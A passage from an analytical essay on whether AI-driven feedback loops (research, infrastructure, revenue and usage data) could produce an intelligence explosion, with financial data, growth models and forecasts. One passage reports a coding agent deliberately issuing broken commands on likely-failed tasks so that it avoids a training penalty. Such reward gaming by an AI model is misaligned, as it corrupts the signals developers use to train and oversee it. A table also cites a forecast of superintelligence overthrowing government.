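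New hardware can also start another spurt. A kernel that has reached its limit on one chip has to be rewritten for the next, and agents can then look for gains again. The slow chip loop can therefore keep creating work for the fast software loop. Some other kinds of improvement are also much further from their limits than kernels are, and the long run of gains from better training algorithms may continue. If one spurt began before the last had ended, the result could look like continuous acceleration.

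The process that finds the improvements may also need to get better. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, survey research on recursive self-improvement, including several infrastructure projects. OpenRSI speeds up model serving and builds each round on changes that have passed independent checks, while InfraRSI applies lessons from one type of chip to another. Liu and colleagues warn that a series of such gains doesn't show that the mechanism that finds and selects changes has improved. A fixed search procedure can also find one gain after another until few are left.

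A fairer test gives an old and a revised improver the same starting system and the same budget. Liu and colleagues describe two such experiments, neither specifically about infrastructure. In the first, on a system called AIDE², the scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which improver was better. In the second, on MetaRSI-v1, the revised improver gained 7.2 points in the next round and 26.2 over five rounds, compared with 4.9 and 20.7 for the old one. The revised improver was clearly better there, but both improvers' gains still shrank over successive rounds.

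## Do revenue and data from wide use feed back into capability?

AI companies pay for chips and data centres with money from customers and investors. In the revenue loop, a more capable model brings in more revenue or investment, which the company spends on compute to build a better model. In the data loop, the company can train its next model on records of how people use the current one. Both loops can run without anyone wanting a capability explosion, because customers are after working software and lenders are after the interest on their loans.

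Genewein and colleagues' growth factors imply that higher spending on chips accounts for about 38 per cent of the growth in effective compute. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would double about 2.2 times a year instead of 3.5.

### From customers to chips

The first link, from capability to revenue, is currently very strong. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, add up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. (Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share, so the total is rough.)

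One explanation is that coding agents became good enough in late 2025 to be worth a lot of money, and customers rushed to buy them. ChatGPT similarly helped OpenAI's revenue grow more than tenfold in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If coding agents follow the same pattern, revenue growth will slow again unless models reach another threshold, such as handling large projects or office work outside programming.

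Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent, and that price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters. When rivals force prices down, customers keep some of the gain from a better model, and the developer can't spend that money on chips.

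Serving customers also uses compute. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text the models process, so more sales usually require more compute. Better chips and software make each request cheaper, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that usage has grown faster than costs have fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, almost 60 per cent of its revenue. Only the compute that isn't used to serve customers can help build the next model.

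The chipmakers are growing fast too. Nvidia, the largest, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, with about 93 per cent coming from data centres, according to Xinhua. But revenue also rises when chips get more expensive, so computing power is a better measure of what AI companies are getting. In October Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its earlier estimate for chip capacity, which Cunningham and colleagues cited in September, was 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Over two years, capacity would grow roughly 6-fold at the newer rate and 11-fold at the earlier one.

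The leading companies' revenue is therefore growing faster than the supply of chips. For a while, they can still get more chips by outbidding other users. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That gave Anthropic more compute without adding any to the world's supply.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, so after five years they use about 80 per cent. If the world's supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach the same share in three years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute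 only if the world's supply quadrupled too, and spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Investors pay first

Revenue doesn't yet cover what the leading companies spend. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI told investors in February to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and a July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

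Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to covering its costs. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, compared with $13.5 billion in a quarter at OpenAI (both figures are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Anthropic had made a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs considerably more than compute under long contracts, and on $2 billion in charges for an employee donation scheme.

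Long contracts require somebody to pay for the hardware up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, and if Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of that $30 billion, but wanted 8.5 per cent on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such protection and is repaid last.

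In November 2026, Anthropic raised roughly $79 billion before fees by selling about 956 million of its own shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That was enough to pay for two years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

Expectations can therefore drive investment before results arrive. Investors who believe a better model will make a lot of money pay for the compute to train it, which makes that model more likely to appear. Disappointing revenue has the opposite effect. Lenders charge more interest, companies order fewer chips, the next model improves less, and investors have a reason to lend even less.

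A break like this could be severe because the companies have committed to spending so much. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These run over about two decades but equal 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay for them comfortably. Its suppliers Google and Broadcom are also exposed because they have guaranteed part of the debt that pays for their own chips.

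There are some signs of financial strain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that, as of June, five large cloud companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. An investment manager quoted in Krudy (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, called Anthropic's valuation "too rich for our tastes". In May, Epoch AI described a tight market in which the price of chip time had risen by about 30 per cent that year, but by early December The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Still, investors ordered more Anthropic shares than the company had first planned to sell, at a price above the expected range. Even after a crash, the existing chips would remain, so surviving companies could rent them cheaply and continue their research.

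### What a company can learn from its users

Users of a coding agent constantly judge its work when they accept or reject a suggestion, rewrite part of it, ask for a correction, or move on to the next task. The software also produces signals, such as whether tests pass and whether the agent's code is still there a week later. A company can train its next model to imitate good sessions, turn users' reactions into rewards for reinforcement learning, or build practice exercises from tasks where the model failed.

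In September 2025, Cursor described how it trains its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether people accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 points, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent. The model therefore learns not to make suggestions that are less likely than that to be accepted. Cursor reported that a new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that people accepted them 28 per cent more often. Releasing a new version and collecting enough reactions for the next training step took about two hours, while a new leading model takes months.

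But better suggestions for the next edit are a narrow kind of capability, and people's approval is a poor guide to quality. Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. At that rate, each answer carries only 0.37 bits of information on average, compared with one bit if yes and no were equally likely. It carries even less if people click without reading.

Models can also learn to exploit the scoring. When Cursor extended its method to a coding agent in 2026, it found that the agent sometimes issued a deliberately broken command on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been leaving runs with broken commands out of the training data, so the agent avoided a penalty. The company fixed this by counting those runs as failures.

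Privacy also limits how much usage data developers can train on. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, but the new terms didn't apply to business customers, whose contracts normally rule out such training. Those customers probably have some of the most useful data, such as how a bank investigates a suspicious payment or how an engineering firm checks a design.

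AI companies are looking for other ways to get such data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) points to growing efforts to record people's work, and to imitation workplaces where a model can practise with an email inbox, a chat account and coding tools. It also cites a report that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of how professionals in all fields handle their daily work. These methods cost money, so revenue can help a company get more data, but they don't depend on having many customers.

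Nobody outside the companies knows how much product data contributes to new models. Patel and Han's finding about better data doesn't settle this, because they studied public datasets rather than records of product use. Data can matter a great deal to capability even if the data from product use adds little.

### A model of the data loop

Farboodi and colleagues, three economists at MIT, model an economy in which data from ordinary work drives automation. Firms do each task with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Every task produces data, even when people do it, so workers help train their own replacements. More data makes machines better at a task, with diminishing returns.

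Whether machines eventually take over everything depends on two numbers. The first, *η*, is how strongly data raises productivity. If *η* is 0.5, machines need four times as much data to become twice as productive. The second, *σ*, is how easily the economy can use more of one task's output in place of another's.

Suppose machines do two otherwise identical tasks, and one has twice as much data as the other. The economy then produces 2 to the power *ησ* times as much of the data-rich task. With *η* at 0.5 and *σ* at 1, that task's output and new data are both 1.41 times as high as the other's. Because it already had twice as much data, its data grows more slowly in percentage terms and the other task catches up. With *σ* at 3, it gains 2.83 times as much new data, and its lead keeps widening. The economy moves towards full automation if *σ* is below 1/*η*, but above that value automation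 can stall with machines concentrated in a few tasks.

Even when full automation eventually comes, the last tasks take a long time to automate. The share of tasks that people still do falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/*t*, going from 10 per cent to 5 would take as long as reaching 10 per cent did.

Data from one task can also help with others, for instance when records of tax work improve a model's accounting. If chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, the economy moves towards full automation whatever the values of *η* and *σ*. A closely linked group of tasks may automate quickly as the tasks keep producing data useful to one another, while the rest of the economy lags behind. Programming and AI research could plausibly belong to such a group, since both produce code and test results that a computer can check.

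All of this assumes a fixed stock of machines. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy reinvest its output in more machines, growth becomes infinite in finite time, even with steeply diminishing returns to data. This is partly because data in their model never wears out. That is a strong assumption, since records of how people corrected a 2024 AI model may be of little use in training a 2027 one. The result also doesn't show when the explosion would happen, and it depends on investment as well as data.

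### Broad automation or automated research?

The revenue and data loops grow stronger as AI spreads through the economy, but the development loop needs AI only inside a few companies. Researchers disagree about which will matter more.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI essay, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that the largest effects of AI will come from millions of AI workers in ordinary jobs, whose output pays for more compute. In their view, research and development directly accounts for only a modest part of economic growth, and an economy can also grow by adding workers and equipment. They also thought that a researcher's whole job would be hard to automate because it involves much more than reasoning, so by the time AI could do all of it, AI would already be doing a great deal of other work.

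Epoch AI's GATE model, which Erdil and Barnett helped to build, represents that process as a set of equations. The economy divides its output among consumption, ordinary equipment, chips and AI research. More chips and better algorithms let AI take over a larger share of tasks, and the economy divides its compute between training AI and running it as labour. The automated work raises output, which leaves more to invest in the next round. Increasing investment very suddenly costs extra, which limits how fast chip production can grow.

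In the basic version of GATE, investors foresee the returns and so invest heavily long before AI has automated most work. Anthropic's lenders did much the same when they financed chips for a company with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, though they could be wrong about the returns. Because the model's investors can't be wrong, the basic version leaves out the possibility of a boom that collapses when revenue comes too late.

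Forethought expects software research to lead capability growth. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a case where AI does all the work of AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed, which excludes the revenue loop's main contribution, more hardware. The paper estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and finds that this progress has probably outpaced the growth in research effort behind it. If so, AI systems that improve their own software could keep speeding up progress without more chips. The paper accepts that fixed hardware would limit the number of experiments, but expects more efficient algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs.

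The two sides partly answer different questions. Erdil and Barnett's title is about economic value, and most of that value could well come from ordinary jobs even if a small group of automated researchers produced the capability behind it. Cunningham and colleagues describe the extreme case, a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while economic output hardly changes. This could happen if AI's research skills improved much faster than the skills it needs for most other work.

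The main disagreement is whether research can keep speeding up without much more compute. The InnovationEval agents failed to match the human method, which gives some reason to doubt that it can. But AI researchers also use coding agents, which were the first product to bring in enormous revenue. This makes it harder to separate automating the economy from automating research, as Erdil and Barnett do, because both begin with the same tool.

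The research loop is faster at first, because money raised for chips in early 2026 will still be paying for new deliveries in summer 2027. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower. But if research gains fade after a few years, further capability growth will depend more on compute. By then the leading companies may be using most of the world's AI chips, and getting many more will require the kind of economic growth that Erdil and Barnett expect.

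### Could a company keep its best model to itself?

The development loop can run without customers, because a company can use a new model for its own research and never sell access to it. The core loop in Cunningham and colleagues' equations works just as well without any economic output. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' internal use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year.

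The revenue loop does need customers or investors, but a company with plenty of cash could work in secret, without customers, for some time. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and the share sale added about $79 billion. If all its revenue disappeared, that money would cover more than five years of compute at the third-quarter rate of $10 billion per quarter. But Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year, and if that continued, the money would run out in about a year and a half, even with nothing spent on staff.

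Selling an older or weaker model would avoid most of this problem. Customers pay for the best model they can get, so the company only needs to match what its rivals sell. It could even free up compute for research, because very large models take a lot of compute to serve. But it could lose customers if a rival releases something better.

A company that keeps a model internal loses only part of the data loop. It gives up feedback from millions of users doing work outside AI research, which would matter most for automating the wider economy. But it keeps the data from its own researchers' sessions, where skilled people correct the model on the tasks involved in building its successor, and no customer contract prevents it from training on that data.

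## When do the loops add up to an explosion?

AI already helps improve AI through research, infrastructure, revenue and data. These loops could run for decades without an explosion, because each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loops must be to overcome this, starting from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation.

### From diminishing returns to a threshold

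Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. If working 1 per cent longer produces 0.5 per cent more code, the elasticity of code with respect to working time is 0.5.

Suppose a research team of fixed size keeps improving algorithmic efficiency, *A*. The growth rate of *A* is the amount the team adds in a year divided by *A*. When *A* is 1 per cent higher, the team's yearly addition has to be 1 per cent larger to keep the growth rate constant. Past discoveries help with new ones, but the easiest have already been made, so the yearly addition may be only 0.4 per cent larger. The elasticity is then 0.4, and the growth rate gradually falls.

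AI gives efficiency a second way to feed back on itself. Better algorithms make the next model more capable, and that model helps the team find further improvements. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the team's yearly improvements by 0.8 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Adding the direct effect of 0.4 gives a total elasticity of 0.8.

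Progress accelerates when the total exceeds one, because the yearly improvements then grow faster than *A*. If the AI loop in this example were twice as strong, the total would be 1.2 and growth would speed up, even with the same number of people and chips.

Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explosion. The loops' total can pass one while people still do part of the research, and a fully automated laboratory can still slow down if good ideas run out quickly enough.

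### Three kinds of growth

Suppose efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, which would multiply it by about 2.7 each year if the rate held. With a constant total elasticity *E*, efficiency after *t* years is [1 + (1 − *E*)*t*]^(1/(1 − *E*)) times its starting level. When *E* is exactly one, the multiple is *e*^*t*.

| Total elasticity | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Growth rate after 3 years |
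|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5-fold | 5.4-fold | 10-fold | 19-fold | 63% a year |
| 1.0 | 2.7-fold | 7.4-fold | 20-fold | 55-fold | 100% a year |
| 1.2 | 3.1-fold | 13-fold | 98-fold | 3,125-fold | 250% a year |

At 0.8, progress fizzles out, meaning that its growth rate keeps falling, but efficiency still rises tenfold in three years, so even a fizzle can be very disruptive. At 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after five years, so it must stop describing the real world before then.

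The three cases look similar after one year. The largest gap, between 2.5-fold and 3.1-fold, is smaller than the disagreement between published estimates of how fast algorithms improve today. Someone who saw only the first year could easily mistake an explosion for growth that will slow down.

### How strong is the development loop?

To put real numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experimental compute and AI agents into one quantity, research effort. The loop then has three links:

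- **From research effort to efficiency.** Both have roughly tripled each year, so a doubling of effort has gone with a doubling of efficiency. This link has a strength of 1.
- **From efficiency to capability.** Across models, each doubling of training compute has gone with about 4.5 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.
- **From capability to research effort.** This is how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point, and there is very little direct evidence about it.

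Acceleration can sustain itself only if doubling efficiency more than doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points to a model's score, so each point has to raise research effort by the 15 per cent given earlier, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

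The estimate of 9 per cent starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at the time found no clear gain from using AI for engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To meet the threshold, uplift would have had to reach nearly 12-fold over those points.

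In the equation's units, the loop's strength is 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, which is below the threshold of 1. Here 0.087 is the continuous version of 9 per cent, and 6.5 is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency. The 0.56 already includes diminishing returns, through the first link.

A loop strength of 0.56 can still make a large difference. If companies keep adding people and experimental compute at a steady rate, each round of improvements produces another round 0.56 times as large. The total, 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + ..., is about 2.3, so algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. At a strength of 0.8, they would improve 5 times as fast. The roughly doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold. That pace would fade if the company stopped adding people and compute.

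### How much could the estimate change?

The strength of the first link is the easiest to challenge. The threefold figure for algorithms comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, whereas a 2026 estimate for all of AI development is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the first link has a strength of 2.1 instead of 1, and the whole loop has a strength of 1.2, above the threshold. Another study found that small models gain only 1.5-fold a year from better pretraining algorithms. With that figure, the loop's strength would be about 0.2. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold since companies began running agents on a large scale, which would weaken the link.

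The uplift figure is probably too high, as Anthropic itself says, and it was for a different model, Mythos Preview. With a twofold uplift, the loop's strength falls to 0.28. Research effort also normally rises by less than the uplift, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the third link, without surveys. A company can get more AI labour by running more copies of a model or by using a better model. From older estimates of this trade-off, they calculate that one index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the percentage increase in research effort equals the percentage increase in AI labour multiplied by AI labour's share of that budget. With a share of 10 per cent, one index point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. For one point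 to add 15 per cent, the company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers.

No company has published this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. This method therefore suggests that 9 per cent is too high. But the trade-off estimates date back to 2023, and companies may still be spending much less on agents than is worthwhile.

By the same method, the third link is likely to strengthen as companies move more of their budget to AI researchers, because each improvement in the model will then affect more of the research. If the share rose from 10 to 50 per cent, one index point would have five times the effect. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding has increased 100-fold, which suggests a rapid shift in this direction, though from a very small base.

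The 9 per cent is also an average. Suppose uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. Its growth would then have risen from 6 to 19 per cent a point, and the loop could already be above the threshold. I invented that split, but something like it is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The loop's strength could also fall again, as it does at the end of a growth spurt.

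### Adding money

The development loop's 0.56 is based on a fixed amount of training compute, but the revenue loop keeps adding more. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the added compute can make up for a weak development loop because acceleration depends on the sum of the two loops' strengths.

If each index point raises spending on training compute by some percentage, multiplying that percentage by the same 6.5 gives the revenue loop's strength. The development loop leaves a gap of 0.44. To close it, each point would have to raise that spending by roughly 7 per cent (0.44 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.07). This is an illustration using their equation, and they haven't calibrated the economic loops themselves.

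Seven per cent looks small next to recent revenue growth. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, or about 19 per cent for each of the 16 points. But better models can't account for all of that growth, because existing models would have kept winning customers even if no better ones had appeared. Much of the revenue also goes on serving customers.

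The calculation assumes that the amount of compute added each year rises in proportion to revenue or output, so a company with twice the revenue adds twice as much new compute. This is a strong assumption. It is reasonable for one company in a large market, but if all the leading companies doubled their orders at once, they would drive up chip prices and get less than twice as much. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the extra experiments, agents and data that the money could buy. Including these would lower the 7 per cent.

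Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend this reasoning to a network of research fields in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Progress in one field helps the others. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip design. Growth becomes explosive if these technological loops and the economic loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5 per cent of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years.

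The 5 per cent is striking, but the simulation assumes that the hardest step, the full automation of software research, is already complete. It mainly shows the effect of combining loops. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which draws on related mathematics, likewise concludes that overall progress is more likely to accelerate than its estimates for any single loop suggest.

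### What if AI did all the research?

Forethought's 2025 paper on fully automated research with fixed hardware illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month.

Suppose two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and the four researchers after that need 4.5 months to write 18. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

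If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, just over 1.1 months and so on. In theory, infinitely many of them fit into eight months. The dividing line between doublings that speed up and doublings that slow down is a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

Forethought uses real data to estimate how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above one. The paper's best guess is between 1 and 4, but it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 to account for the fixed stock of chips. Even at 0.7, software efficiency might improve 30-fold in the first year if the first doubling took a month.

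This number is essentially the first link in Cunningham and colleagues' loop, which they put at 1. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling efficiency today raises research effort by only about half, because research still depends on people and experiments. A loop that is too weak for an explosion today could become strong enough just because AI takes over more of the work.

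Whether the loops add up to an explosion depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Tadepalli (2026) tries to measure this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In this model, AI has to learn to do a larger share of research tasks (capability) and, at the same time, do each of them with less compute (efficiency).

Neither automating more tasks nor making AI more efficient is enough alone. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and no task can replace another. The researchers can concentrate on the other 10 per cent, so research can speed up at most tenfold, however efficient AI becomes. Now suppose AI learns every task but its efficiency never improves. If the laboratory's chips can do the work of 1,000 people, it has the equivalent of 1,100 researchers and can't get more without buying chips. Ideas keep getting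 harder to find, so progress eventually slows.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. If research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's test tasks, every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, capability scores 3.45. Efficiency scores only 1.07, because the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow almost as fast.

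Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 per cent chance of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. Learning its true rate of improvement would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

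Published estimates for the efficiency condition range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, so the answer can depend on the choice of data. The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

### How much do delays matter?

The equations so far assume that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, a company has to test the idea, train a new model and put it to work. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time" and shows that it largely determines how extreme growth can become.

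Suppose faster computers speed up the AI researchers who design the next computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because building and testing always take that long. After three years and nine months, the doublings stop getting shorter, and speed then grows at a steady exponential rate, 16-fold every year.

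Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. With a fixed generation time, growth can be faster than exponential, but only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date. He thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. Progress might then accelerate as AI takes over from people, settle at a much faster steady rate and finally level off.

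Forethought is more optimistic that the delay can be shortened. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could use some of the gain to cut a two-month training run to about three weeks, and use the rest to make the model's training effectively ten times larger. Repeating this would make each run shorter than the last. But Ord's point still applies if some other step, such as testing, can't keep getting faster.

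*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds the delay into the equation. Its threshold resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. Gains grow from cycle to cycle if a small improvement in AI leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next development cycle, and shrink if it leads to less than one. Burtsev compares how much better AI becomes at helping research with how much harder research becomes.

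When the reproduction number is above one, the length of the cycle limits how fast the gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a cycle of one year, an initial gain takes at least 3.8 years to double, no matter how many chips or people the company adds. A three-month cycle cuts that minimum to just under a year. More chips and people speed up progress even when the number is below one, so fast progress alone doesn't show whether the number is above one.

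Burtsev expects explosive growth to end within any one approach to AI because each approach can improve AI only up to a limit. In one version of his model, the reproduction number might start at 2 and fall to 1 by the time AI is halfway to that limit. Growth then stops compounding unless somebody finds a new approach.

His most important result for the deployment argument is that several companies together can sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, 0.4 times as much at the other. Each laboratory's own loop is below the threshold of 1, but the total is 1.1, so the pair can sustain acceleration. Both laboratories could therefore measure their own loops correctly as below the threshold and still be part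 of an explosion that neither had planned.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model the narrow acceleration described earlier by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy.

Broad capabilities accelerate too if better algorithms keep helping them as much as before, but that effect may weaken. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithmic efficiency is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. If each 1 per cent rise in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1. AI would then improve ever faster at making algorithms efficient, while its progress in, say, management or nursing slowed down.

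This could happen because an agent can quickly check whether a program runs faster, whereas it may take years to find out whether a business strategy works. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration first, which would also include other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. AI could solve famous problems and still be unreliable at messier jobs.

An AI system's average time between mistakes could rise to infinity on a particular date, but Ord warns that this would only mean it had stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity. He says the same of METR's time horizons, so Tadepalli's high score for capability may apply more to tasks like METR's than to AI research as a whole.

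An acceleration in one narrow area could still spread to other capabilities. An AI system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples, and broad capabilities could then catch up quickly.

### What forecasters expect

The first three forecasts below appear in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Christiano's comes from a summary by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The last two come from Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

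| Date | Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Experts in a METR pilot study | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| August 2025 | Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in the same study | The same | 8% |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | By the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor without help | 60% |
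| November 2026 | Paul Christiano | Within a year, superintelligence could overthrow the government if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% |
| November 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher | The same | Over 50% |

Somebody could accept both Clark's 60 per cent and the METR experts' 20 per cent. Clark's forecast is about what AI could do without help, not how fast progress would be afterwards. If each successor found it harder to make the next improvement, progress could slow down even if Clark were right.

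METR's pilot study is also the oldest forecast and predates the recent speed-up at Anthropic. That speed-up is at one company and isn't measured in effective compute, but I suspect the same forecasters would give higher numbers today.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly by watching AI's progress in areas where answers are easy to check and considering what it implies for AI research. His forecast therefore depends heavily on AI research being enough like mathematics, and on the gains then spreading to every other field.

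Erdil and Kokotajlo give different forecasts for the same event, though both told Patel that the difference in their probabilities wasn't huge. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

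## What slows the loops down?

A growth spurt ends when the work that AI doesn't improve comes to dominate the whole. The loops slow down in roughly the same way, though the slow part may be a person, a chip, a building site or a cautious customer.

### Amdahl's law

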